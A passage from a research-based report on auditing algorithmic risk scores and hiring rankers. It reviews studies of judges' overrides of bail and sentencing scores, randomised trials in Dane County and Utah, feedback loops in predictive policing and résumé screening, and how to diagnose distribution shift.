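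*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) compares bail decisions before and after the law, using records of more than a million criminal cases. In the first months, the share of people granted release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The share who actually got out of jail rose by only 4 points, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who calculated that it would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The difference between 13 and 4 is probably partly due to people who would have paid bail and gone home anyway.

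Even this change faded, and more than half of it had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. An auditor who had looked only at the first few months would have missed the decline.

Kentucky's 2011 law changed several things at once, so comparing outcomes before and after it cannot isolate the effect of the score. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) made a sharper comparison, between people booked into jail in a large Texas county just before and just after a sudden policy change. It found that adopting a score increased release without payment and reduced detention, mainly for poor defendants. So Kentucky's result does not mean that judges always go back to their old habits.

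### Overrides by race

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the same Kentucky law but tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Judges could already see the risk levels before June 2011, and staff calculated them the same way throughout the study period. The new recommendation covered only low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, so Albright used high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Anything else that made judges more lenient towards all defendants that summer would have shown up in the high-risk cases too.

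Before the law, about 30 per cent of both white and Black defendants avoided money bail. In 142,089 cases, the recommendation raised white defendants' share by 17.5 percentage points, but Black defendants' share by only 9.4.

Albright also worked out what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations exactly. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so an audit of the score alone would have missed about two thirds of it.

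Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from which judges followed it. When Albright accounted for differences in how individual judges responded, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation.

This can happen even when every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose the score recommends release for everyone. One judge sees 80 people from Group A and 20 from Group B, and releases them all. Another sees 20 from Group A and 80 from Group B, and releases half of each. Together they release 90 of 100 people in Group A and 60 of 100 in Group B. Equal treatment by each judge doesn't make the people in Group B any better off, but it changes the remedy. A state would have to ask why the second judge rejects so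 many recommendations, since looking for prejudice in individual cases would turn up little.

The reason for the pattern is uncertain. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges politically. The public can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble. After 2011, judges could share the blame for a release with the legislature. Elected judges in racially mixed counties may have expected this to protect them less. But those counties also differ in other ways, and the link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural.

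The 2025 version of Albright's paper estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Its abstract and introduction leave out the comparison by race, so the racial result is best treated as provisional. Adding a line of advice changed decisions even though the risk level stayed the same, so an auditor's test has to use the exact form or screen that judges see.

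### Virginia's sentencing score

Virginia judges see a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. The legislature wanted courts to divert the lowest-risk quarter of the drug and property offenders who would otherwise have gone to prison or jail.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when courts adopted a risk assessment tool. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But overall incarceration did not fall, and public safety did not detectably improve.

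Judges departed from the recommendations in a pattern that suggests they had aims other than preventing crime. Age is the clearest example. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they receive higher risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides the score for a 19-year-old may understand the risk and still choose leniency, so an auditor who counted every override as an error would be wrong about such cases.

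Stevenson and Doleac found racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it, according to a talk summary in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). According to Albright, they found that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score.

As in Kentucky, the effect seems to have weakened. Stevenson and Doleac reported in an earlier version of the paper that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, found that use of the score varied widely within Virginia and that judges were divided about it. A state average can therefore hide differences between courts that follow the score closely and courts that hardly look at it.

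### The randomised trials

Random assignment avoids most of the doubts about timing. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. Case numbers ran in order and prosecutors couldn't manipulate them, so the two sets of cases should have been alike except for whether the judge saw the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 people in the trial.

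The judge set cash bail in 25 per cent of cases without the score and 26 per cent with it, but the recommendations suggest that the score did make a difference. The counts below are from the same trial, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| Recommendation | Cash bail, score hidden | Cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise to return | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
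| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

When the judge could see the recommendation, decisions agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often. Some people got a more lenient decision and others a harsher one, and these changes cancelled out overall.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the decisions became more accurate. This is difficult because nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done if the judge had released them, which is known as the selective labels problem. Random assignment gets around this. Suppose that judges release 75 of every 100 people with or without the score, and that 20 of those released without it are rearrested, against 15 of those released with it. Because the two groups are alike, the same number in each would have been rearrested if the judges had released everyone. Judges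 who saw the score must therefore have set bail for five more people who would have been rearrested and five fewer who would not. The method can measure the difference in accuracy between decisions made with and without the score without knowing the full error rate of either. It assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

In Dane County, showing the judge the score did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, either overall or for white people, non-white people, men or women. The score recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white people.

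The trial is less informative about changes in the gaps between groups. The published counts give these shares of people released on a signed promise:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| White people | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white people | 72.7% | 73.7% |

The gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12 points, but Imai and colleagues regard this as only suggestive evidence. The racial gap fell from about 4 points to 1, and they conclude that the score had little effect on it. But with samples of this size, the margin of error on the change in the racial gap is about 8 points either way, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the one Albright found in Kentucky. The results are also interim, with one year of follow-up.

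*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from a larger trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided 9,855 cases from paper files, without a hearing. The judges were much harsher than the score recommended. Seeing the score had a clear effect, but they still rejected most of its recommendations for release. They set cash bail when the recommendation was for release in 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without the score and 46.1 per cent of those decided with it. Of the people recommended for release, judges released about 20 per cent when they couldn't see the recommendation and 28 per cent when they could.

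When using PSA scores, a judge in Wisconsin was more lenient than the local recommendations and judges in Utah were harsher, so a result from one court is a poor guide to how judges in another will use the scores.

### Recruiters and biased advice

The closest comparable experiment in hiring tested how people respond to deliberately biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. Simulating the AI let the researchers control which race it favoured and how strongly. The résumés were of similar quality and signalled race through names and affinity group memberships.

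Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice favoured no race. When the advice was biased, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90 per cent of the time. Some followed biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

Taking an implicit association test first reduced this a little. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person links race with social status. Participants who took it were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes about race and job status, though this may be partly because the test hinted at the purpose of the study.

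Participants followed the advice far more closely than the judges in Utah or Kentucky did. The participants were not choosing staff for their own employers, and with candidates this similar they had little reason to disagree with the AI. Judges have habits, other information and a reputation to protect. The 90 per cent figure is also a maximum, reached under the most biased advice. But real candidates near the cut-off for a shortlist are often hard to tell apart too, and a biased ranking is likely to have the most influence there.

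### Whether human review is a safeguard

Vendors and public bodies often answer criticism of a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, as Workday has in the Mobley case. Errors in the score would matter much less if that person caught them.

The Dane County trial gives this argument some support. The judge rejected many recommendations for cash bail, and if the court had followed them all, more people would have faced unnecessary bail. The judge also had information that the score didn't include, such as the police account of the arrest and sometimes the defendant's job and family ties.

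Other evidence is much less favourable. In a US city where judges could override a pretrial algorithm, only a small fraction did better than the algorithm, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary of work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. In Kentucky, overrides made the racial gap wider than the score alone would have. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment showed no racial preference of their own but adopted the AI's racial preference.

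Many recruiters are also poorly placed to catch errors. If a ranker sends a recruiter 45 men and 5 women from a pool of 1,000 applicants, a fair choice from that list will still produce about nine men for every woman. The recruiter can remove people who should not be on the list, but never sees the women the ranker left out. The software's written reasons may not reveal the bias either, as Karvonen and Marks found.

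Human review is therefore best treated as a second decision with its own error rates. An employer or court that relies on it as a safeguard should be able to show that reviewers reverse wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and do so about equally well for each group. The override rate alone doesn't show whether they do, because reviewers with a high rate could be overriding at random, and those with a low rate might be seeing mostly good recommendations.

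### Designing the test

The basic test compares decisions made with the tool to decisions on similar cases made without it. Dane County's design is easy to copy. The court or employer calculates the score and records the recommendation for every case, but shows the score in only a random half. The auditor can then see how often people would have agreed with the recommendation without seeing the score, which the auditor can't learn from a log of overrides alone.

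A judge who sees the score in every other case may learn how it works and apply the same reasoning to cases without it, which would make the score's effect look smaller. Assigning whole courts or recruiting teams to work with or without the tool reduces this problem but requires many more cases. Judges also differ in how readily they respond to the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) replaced the real judge in the Dane County data with simulated ones to show how such differences can bias the estimated effect. In hiring, the auditor also has to check that the group without the tool isn't using another one, because, as Castleman and colleagues note, some recruiters reportedly use chatbots without their employer's approval.

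For each group, the auditor should report the recommendations, the decisions and the overrides in each direction, first for all decision-makers together and then within each court or team. In Kentucky, the combined figures showed the racial gap, and the breakdown by judge showed where it came from. If random assignment is impossible, the auditor can use a group that the new policy doesn't cover as the comparison, as Albright did with high-risk defendants.

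The sample has to be large enough to detect a change in the gap between groups, which takes far more cases than detecting a change in the average. The Dane County trial would have needed about four times as many people, or roughly 7,600, to halve its 8-point margin of error.

The test also has to run long enough for people to get used to the tool. There is no standard period, but in Kentucky more than half of the initial effect disappeared within about four and a half years. A court that can't hide a score from half its judges for that long can run a shorter trial, then hide the score in a small random share of cases each year.

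## Testing for feedback loops

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs shape the data later used to train or evaluate it. For example, when a judge or recruiter acts on a score, the decision creates new records, some of which become part of that data. An audit on the day of release can't detect a feedback loop, because the data change only after the system has influenced decisions.

### How outputs return as data

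Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and the police send patrols there. Officers record the offences they come across. Offences in places without patrols enter the records only if somebody reports them. The next forecast uses the updated records, so the police tend to send patrols back to the same places.

A risk score can create a feedback loop when an early court decision affects how a person is scored later. *Compounding Injustice* (O'Brien, 2021) describes the case of Terrence Wilkerson, whom New York police arrested in 2000, at 19, for a robbery he did not commit. The court judged him likely to miss his hearing and set bail he could not pay. After ten months in jail, he accepted a plea deal and went to prison for two years. Police arrested him again 17 years later for another robbery he did not commit. An algorithm counted the old conviction,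 and the court set bail at $25,000. A judge then noticed how weak the evidence was and cut bail to $2,500, and Wilkerson was eventually acquitted. One case can't show how common such cascades are, and O'Brien says empirical research on them is lacking.

In hiring, the loop comes from selective labels, because only the people a firm hires produce performance records.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops into five types by what the decision changes. The table applies these types to hiring and criminal justice.

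| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who appears before the system | A group with few job offers stops applying |
| Individual | The person | A defendant loses a job while in jail and becomes more likely to offend |
| Feature | The person's recorded inputs | A guilty plea made in jail adds points to the next score |
| Model | The data used to train or test the model | Only hired applicants have performance records |
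| Outcome | The result being predicted | Weekly reporting creates appointments that a person can miss |

An auditor who asks only whether the vendor retrains the model will look for just one kind of feedback loop. A loop can also run through the inputs of a model that never changes. For example, the points in the Public Safety Assessment are fixed, but a conviction that resulted from detention can still raise a person's next score.

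Applicants can also change their behaviour in response to a selection rule. Microsoft Research describes a theoretical model in which people decide whether to gain a qualification based on their group's chance of being selected. If the threshold is too high for one group, fewer of its members pursue the qualification, and the next round of data then appears to justify the threshold. In this model, separate rules for each group could help or hurt, while subsidising the cost of qualifying raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate.

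Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can preserve, strengthen or reduce bias. If a firm interviews some applicants its model underrates and they do well, their results raise the model's estimates for similar applicants.

### The urn model of predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the policing loop with an urn model from probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in Area A and a black ball for each one in Area B. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and send their only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. The more records an area has, the more often the officer goes there and the more records it gains.

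Suppose the police have 1,000 patrols per round and divide them in proportion to the crimes recorded in the previous round, which were 60 in area A and 40 in area B. They record only the crimes that patrols find. If a patrol in either area finds a crime 10 per cent of the time, then on average the 600 patrols in A find 60 crimes and the 400 in B find 40. The police divide the next round's patrols the same way, so they keep recording 50 per cent more crime in A, even though the two areas have equal crime.

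Now suppose the rate in A is 11 per cent. The 600 patrols there find 66 crimes, and the 400 in B still find 40. A's share of the records rises to 62.3 per cent, so it gets 623 patrols in the next round. These find 68.5 crimes on average, compared with 37.7 in B, and the gap keeps growing. The table shows how many of the 1,000 patrols go to Area A.

| Round | 10% in both areas | 11% in A, 10% in B | 10% in A, 11% in B |
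|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | 623 | 577 |
| 3 | 600 | 645 | 554 |
| 6 | 600 | 707 | 482 |
| 11 | 600 | 796 | 366 |
| 21 | 600 | 910 | 182 |
| 51 | 600 | 994 | 13 |
| Patrols in proportion to true crime | 500 | 524 | 476 |

In the last column, the loop removes the old bias against A and then creates a much larger one against B. The split is nearly right in round 6, so an auditor who tested only then would approve the system.

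How quickly patrols concentrate in one area depends on how long the police keep old records. In the table, they discard records after one round. Ensign and colleagues prove that an urn that keeps every record also ends up sending all patrols to the area with more crime, even when the crime rates are 10 and 11 per cent. But if that area starts with 60 records and the other with 40, the file would need billions of records at those rates before one area had 90 per cent of the patrols. A real system may be retired long before it reaches the outcome in the proof.

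The feedback loop develops faster when the areas differ more and old records are discarded sooner. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimated rates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, removing 1 per cent of the records each day. Those rates would have justified sending 57 per cent of patrols to the area with more drug use, but its share approached 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

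Chance also matters when the file is small. If an urn starts with six red balls and four black ones and the crime rates are equal, Area B has about a one-in-four chance of eventually getting more than half the patrols. Two cities with the same software and the same crime rates could therefore end up with opposite patrol patterns.

### Correcting for where the police went

To correct the feedback loop, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. The chance of discarding a record equals the share of patrols that went to its area. With 600 patrols in A and 400 in B, the police keep 40 per cent of the discoveries in A and 60 per cent of those in B. If the crime rate is 10 per cent in both areas, they keep 24 of the 60 discoveries in A and 24 of the 40 in B, so patrols are split evenly after one round. If A's rate is 11 per cent, they keep 26.4 in A and 24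 in B, which gives A 52.4 per cent of the patrols, the correct share.

Dividing each area's discoveries by its number of patrols gives the same ratio and discards no data. With either method, the police can adjust the records before entering them, without access to the vendor's code. In simulations with PredPol, a widely used commercial product, the correction kept patrols fluctuating around the right split.

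The method assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice a crime in both areas. If officers search more people in A, discoveries per patrol will still overstate crime there. An area that gets no patrols also has no discoveries to adjust.

Crimes that residents report enter the file regardless of where the patrols are, so the police should not discount them in this way. Reports also weaken the feedback loop. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both follow the true crime rates, a 60 to 40 split of patrols between two areas with equal crime gradually evens out. If the crime rate is 11 per cent in A and 10 per cent in the other area, A gets 53.6 per cent of the patrols in the long run under the urn's formula, close to the correct 52.4 per cent.

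That reassuring result holds only if residents of both areas report the same share of crimes. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims report less. Policing can also change how much people report. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of 26 American cities in which 10 per cent more officers per head was associated with a 1.5 per cent rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. In Milwaukee, minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. An auditor therefore can't treat residents' reports as wholly outside the feedback loop.

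### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime for each day of 2011. They also estimated where drug users lived, using a national health survey and a computer-generated population matching the city's. The estimates showed drug users all over the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to places that the records already over-represented, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

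So far, the algorithm has only reproduced a bias in the records. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and used the larger numbers in later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then grew relative to the rest of the city. Because the 20 per cent was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime, but not how much more they find.

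Arrest data from New York provide evidence that arrests can follow police deployment. According to Isaac, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their strategy. Such arrests by officers who patrol public housing rose from none to 3,769, while those by officers on public transport fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. Marijuana use is very unlikely to have changed that much, so a forecast trained on these arrests would have reflected mainly where the police had decided to look.

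Critics of the Oakland study said that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests, and doesn't forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that the Oakland file consisted of crime reports, including some that led to no arrest. She also pointed out that the loop appears whether or not the estimates of drug use are right. Isaac adds that a PredPol lobbyist had told San Francisco police that the software could predict drug crime. Still, a loop is especially likely with drug possession, which rarely has a victim who calls the police, so the result may not hold for burglary.

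The news site The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not have forecasts that PredPol had delivered to police. The Markup obtained such forecasts and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. A feedback loop could have produced those differences, but so could the original records.

### The Los Angeles field trial

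Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, studied real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The choice between the two was random, and the officers didn't know which had picked the areas. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The trial covered 510 days across the three divisions.

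The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's target areas and days when they used the analysts'. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the target areas on algorithm days, but total arrests in the divisions did not rise. The algorithm's areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts' in two divisions, and lower in the third (8.5 against 14.9 per cent).

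This is good evidence that, over several months, forecasts based mainly on victims' reports did not make arrests more biased than analysts' maps did. The researchers acknowledge that it can't show that either set of arrests was fair, and warn that the result may not hold for software that uses data on arrests or on crimes that depend on officers' discretion. Brantingham and Mohler had helped write the 2015 study that first reported the trial, and several of the researchers on that study had a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

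The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so records from both went into the same files. If patrols on algorithm days had distorted those files, the analyst's next map could have changed too, and the comparison would have missed much of the effect. A test for loops has to keep whole areas on one method for months and keep their training data separate.

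The Oakland and Los Angeles studies are compatible. Lum and Isaac simulated a system that learns from crimes the police discover, while the Los Angeles system learned mainly from crimes that victims reported.

### Loops without predictive software

Police forces that stop using forecasting software may still create feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending patrols wherever recorded crime is densest, and found that both produced feedback loops in simulations. They simulated 300 days in eight settings, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents' reports were included, and whether the simulation covered all crimes or only serious assaults.

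PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it also had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period, although in most settings one racial measure changed fastest under a hot-spot method that used a month of data. In some settings patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, so an auditor shouldn't assume which direction a feedback loop will take.

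The simulation treats the police records as a complete list of Baltimore's crimes and gives each crime the same 40 per cent chance of being reported. It therefore can't show the effect of crimes the police never recorded, or of differences in reporting between neighbourhoods.

### One person scored many times

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, applies the urn to a person whom courts or parole officers assess repeatedly. Everyone starts with a 50 per cent chance of a "high risk" label. Each label then changes the chance of getting the same label next time:

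new chance = old chance × i/(i + 1) + label × 1/(i + 1)

Here *i* is the number of the coming assessment, and the label is 1 for high risk and 0 for low risk. After a high label at the first assessment, the chance of another at the second is ½ × ⅔ + ⅓, or 67 per cent. A second high label raises the chance at the third assessment to 75 per cent. Someone who was identical at the start but by luck alone got two low labels has a 25 per cent chance of a high label at the third.

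Early labels matter most because each new one has less weight than the last. In the long run, every level of risk from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, so about a fifth of these identical people end up above 80 per cent and a fifth below 20. Most people end up near 0 or 100 per cent if labels affect their lives more strongly than this, and stay near 50 per cent if the effect is weak.

Laufer warns that a small bias between groups can grow over repeated assessments, but different starting points alone do not make it grow. In the basic model, a group's average chance stays where it began, so a gap of 2 percentage points remains 2 points on average. The gap grows if each assessment adds new bias. For example, if assessors label one group high risk 2 points more often than its current chance warrants each time, the gap in labels is about 5 points by the eleventh assessment.

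The model is theoretical, and nobody has used real scores to estimate how strong the effect is. But Laufer cites a Philadelphia study that used randomly assigned judges and found that detention before trial increased convictions and reduced later income. Both could affect a person's next assessment. The usual validation study follows people for one or two years after a single score, so it would miss most of this process. A rearrest that detention had made more likely might also be counted as a correct prediction.

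### A screener that tries unfamiliar applicants

The hiring loop is easier to break, because a firm can choose to interview people its model has little data on. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary résumé ranker with one that also selects such people. Both models kept learning from their picks, so they differed only in whom they selected.

The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's estimated chance of being hired. Suppose an employer hired 40 of 400 past interviewees from familiar backgrounds (10 per cent) and 2 of 25 from an unfamiliar background (8 per cent). The ordinary ranker ranks the familiar group higher. If the bonus is one standard error, it adds 1.5 percentage points for the familiar group and 5.4 for the unfamiliar one. The totals are 11.5 and 13.4 per cent, so the exploring model interviews more people from the unfamiliar background.

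The interviews correct the estimate whether it was too low or too high. If the firm hires 12 of the next 100, the group's rate rises to 11.2 per cent, and even the ordinary ranker would now rank it higher. If the firm hires only 5, the rate falls to 5.6 per cent and the bonus shrinks to 2.1 points, so the exploring model goes back to ranking the familiar group higher.

At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, adding exploration to the ranking algorithm raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 4.2 per cent to 24.3 per cent. It lowered the estimated number of hires per 100 interviews from 32 to 27, still far above the recruiters' 10. A version of the exploring algorithm without race, ethnicity or gender as inputs also selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

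The hiring rates are estimates because many of the models' picks never had an interview. Li and colleagues therefore also used the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were more lenient than others. Among borderline applicants, who would get an interview only from a more lenient recruiter, those with high scores from the exploring model were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

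The historical data limited how far the researchers could test the loop. A model could learn from one of its picks only if a recruiter had actually interviewed that person, so recruiters' past choices restricted what it learned. In Li and colleagues' separate simulation of changes in applicants' prospects, models that explored learned about the changes more effectively, but exploration does not correct a biased label.

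Without exploration, small differences can compound. The simplest classifier in *Bias in Bios* cut women's share of surgeons from 14.6 to 11.6 per cent in one round. If each round's results became the next round's candidates and the recognition rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to 4.4 per cent after five rounds.

### When retraining on model outputs stays bounded

Some systems retrain on labels that an earlier version produced. Suppose a model's output is always 2 points more biased than its training data, and each new training set is half human labels and half the model's own. At first the output is 2 points more biased than the human labels. Half of the next training set has that excess, so the set as a whole is 1 point more biased than the human labels, and the new output is 3 points more biased. The excess grows to 3.5 and then 3.75 points in the next two rounds, approaching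 a limit of 4.

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a general limit for training sets that keep growing:

largest excess bias = δ × (m + k)/m

Here δ is the maximum difference between a model's bias and that of its first training set, *m* is the number of new human labels per round and *k* is the number of new model labels. If *m* and *k* are equal, the limit is twice δ. If only one new label in ten is human, the limit is ten times δ, or 20 points in the example. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

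The size of δ depends on how the model turns probabilities into labels, as with the threshold effect in a single round. Suppose a model can't tell nurses from doctors in a set of photos, two thirds of which show nurses and the rest doctors. If it always picks the likelier answer, it labels every new photo "nurse". Adding as many new photos as there were old ones then raises the share labelled "nurse" from 67 to 83 per cent. If the model instead labels a random two thirds of the new photos "nurse", the share stays at 67 per cent, but the model gets more photos wrong.

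Experiments broadly matched the theory. Bias stayed stable in a simple image task, but gender bias grew rapidly when models labelled people's roles in photos, a task where δ was large from the start. Text generators' toxic and repetitive output increased less when they sampled words than when they searched for the most likely sentence.

The proof assumes that new cases come from the same population, that δ does not grow as the dataset grows, and that people label their share without influence from the model. A recruiter who has seen the model's ranking doesn't meet the last condition. An employer that retrains on recruiters' decisions should therefore count a decision as a human label only if the recruiter made it without seeing the ranking. If there are no such decisions, the employer can't rely on the formula for reassurance, even though a person made every decision.

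### Tests an auditor can run

Before release, a developer can simulate the feedback loop. *FairSense* (2025) does this for several kinds of system, including a model that sends extra police to the 50 places with the highest crime forecasts. The results depend on unknown quantities, such as how much more crime an extra patrol finds, so the auditor should ask for simulations across a plausible range of values. If bias grows only when one of these quantities exceeds a certain value, the police can measure that quantity once the system is in use.

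Each record should include the reason it was created. For a crime, the file should show whether a resident reported it or a patrol found it, how many patrols the area had, and whether they were sent there because of the forecast. Recording patrols is practical, since the Los Angeles officers used the computers in their cars to log when they entered and left target areas. For an applicant, the file should show the score, the software version, whether the recruiter saw the score, and whether the interview came from the ranking, a referral or a random draw. Without these fields, nobody can apply the correction for patrols or count the independent human labels.

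One test is to make a random share of decisions without the model. The police can send, say, 5 per cent of patrols to places chosen at random to see what the forecasts miss, and an employer can interview a random sample of the applicants its ranking would reject. A small sample gives only a rough answer. If a firm interviews 50 such applicants and hires 5, the true rate among all those rejected could be anywhere from about 3 to 22 per cent. With 50 hires from 500 interviews, the range narrows to about 8 to 13 per cent, so most employers will have to combine several rounds of hiring.

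If a court assigns judges at random, the auditor can compare the later scores of similar defendants who had strict and lenient judges. Higher scores after a strict judge would suggest that the judge's decision raised them. The auditor should then check which inputs changed, for example a new conviction or a lost job.

To **compare successive training sets**, the auditor needs the data behind each version of the model, divided by group and source. In this invented example, two areas have equal crime, but the police send more patrols to Area A each year.

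| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patrols in A | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| Share of patrol-discovered crimes in A | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| Crimes found per 100 patrols in A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Crimes found per 100 patrols in B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of residents' reports from A | 50% | 51% | 50% |

The number of crimes discovered in area A rises only because patrols increase. If crime had moved to A, each patrol there would have found more, and residents would probably have reported more. In hiring, the warning sign is that fewer and fewer applicants from one group have any recorded result, while the success rate of those who get an interview stays the same or rises.

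The auditor can then ask the developer to train the model twice, once on all the records and once with the system's own influence removed or corrected by weighting. Both versions should score the same cases, preferably from the random share. If the gap between groups is clearly larger in the first version, and repeated training runs give the same result, the loop is adding to the bias.

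## Finding out why a deployed system has changed

If a court's tool flags fewer people than it did last year, or an employer's ranker picks worse candidates, the remedy depends on the cause, which can't be identified from the change alone. A tool that now assesses different people may still work as well as it did at release, but if the vendor has replaced the model, the old audit no longer applies.

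### How each cause looks in the data

An auditor should consider five causes. Their technical names come from *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022).

- Different people arrive, for example because an employer starts advertising on a new site. People with the same inputs still have the same chance of the outcome. This is covariate shift, or demographic shift if the relative size of the groups changes.
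- The base rate moves. The outcome becomes more or less common, but the people who have it look the same on paper as before. This is label shift.
- The link between inputs and outcome changes, so that the same inputs now go with a different chance of the outcome. This is concept shift.
- The system's own use alters outcomes, as when a court gives flagged people help that keeps them out of trouble.
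- The vendor replaces the model or changes its settings.

The table shows how four of these causes could affect an invented tool that assesses 1,000 defendants. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, or 100 per cent minus the false negative rate.

| | People flagged | Flags that are right | Rearrest rate among the rest | True positive rate | False positive rate |
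|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 400 | 75% | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| Different people arrive | 300 | 75% | 33% | 49% | 14% |
| The base rate halves | 300 | 50% | 14% | 60% | 20% |
| The inputs predict less well | 400 | 60% | 43% | 48% | 32% |
| Help prevents a third of rearrests among flagged people | 400 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

If the mix of people being assessed changes, a flag still indicates the same risk of rearrest as when the system was deployed, but the error rates change. If the base rate falls, the error rates stay the same and a flag indicates a lower risk of rearrest than before. If the inputs lose predictive power, the number of flags and the total number of rearrests can both stay the same, so an auditor who looks only at totals would miss the change. Helping flagged people lowers their rearrest rate but doesn't change anyone else's.

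A replacement model could produce any of these patterns, and the auditor can check for one without waiting for outcomes, so this is a sensible test to run first. The auditor runs stored cases from last year through the current system. If the scores differ from the original ones, the software or its settings have changed. If the scores match but decisions have changed, the people using the scores may be responding to them differently, as Kentucky's judges did when they went back to their old habits.

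Barrainkua and colleagues note that most real shifts combine several kinds, so the data will seldom match one row exactly. Dates help to separate the causes. A sudden change in the week of a software release or a new law suggests a different cause from a gradual change over five years.

### What survives a change in the base rate

The base-rate row of the table follows from two formulas. Let *p* be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate:

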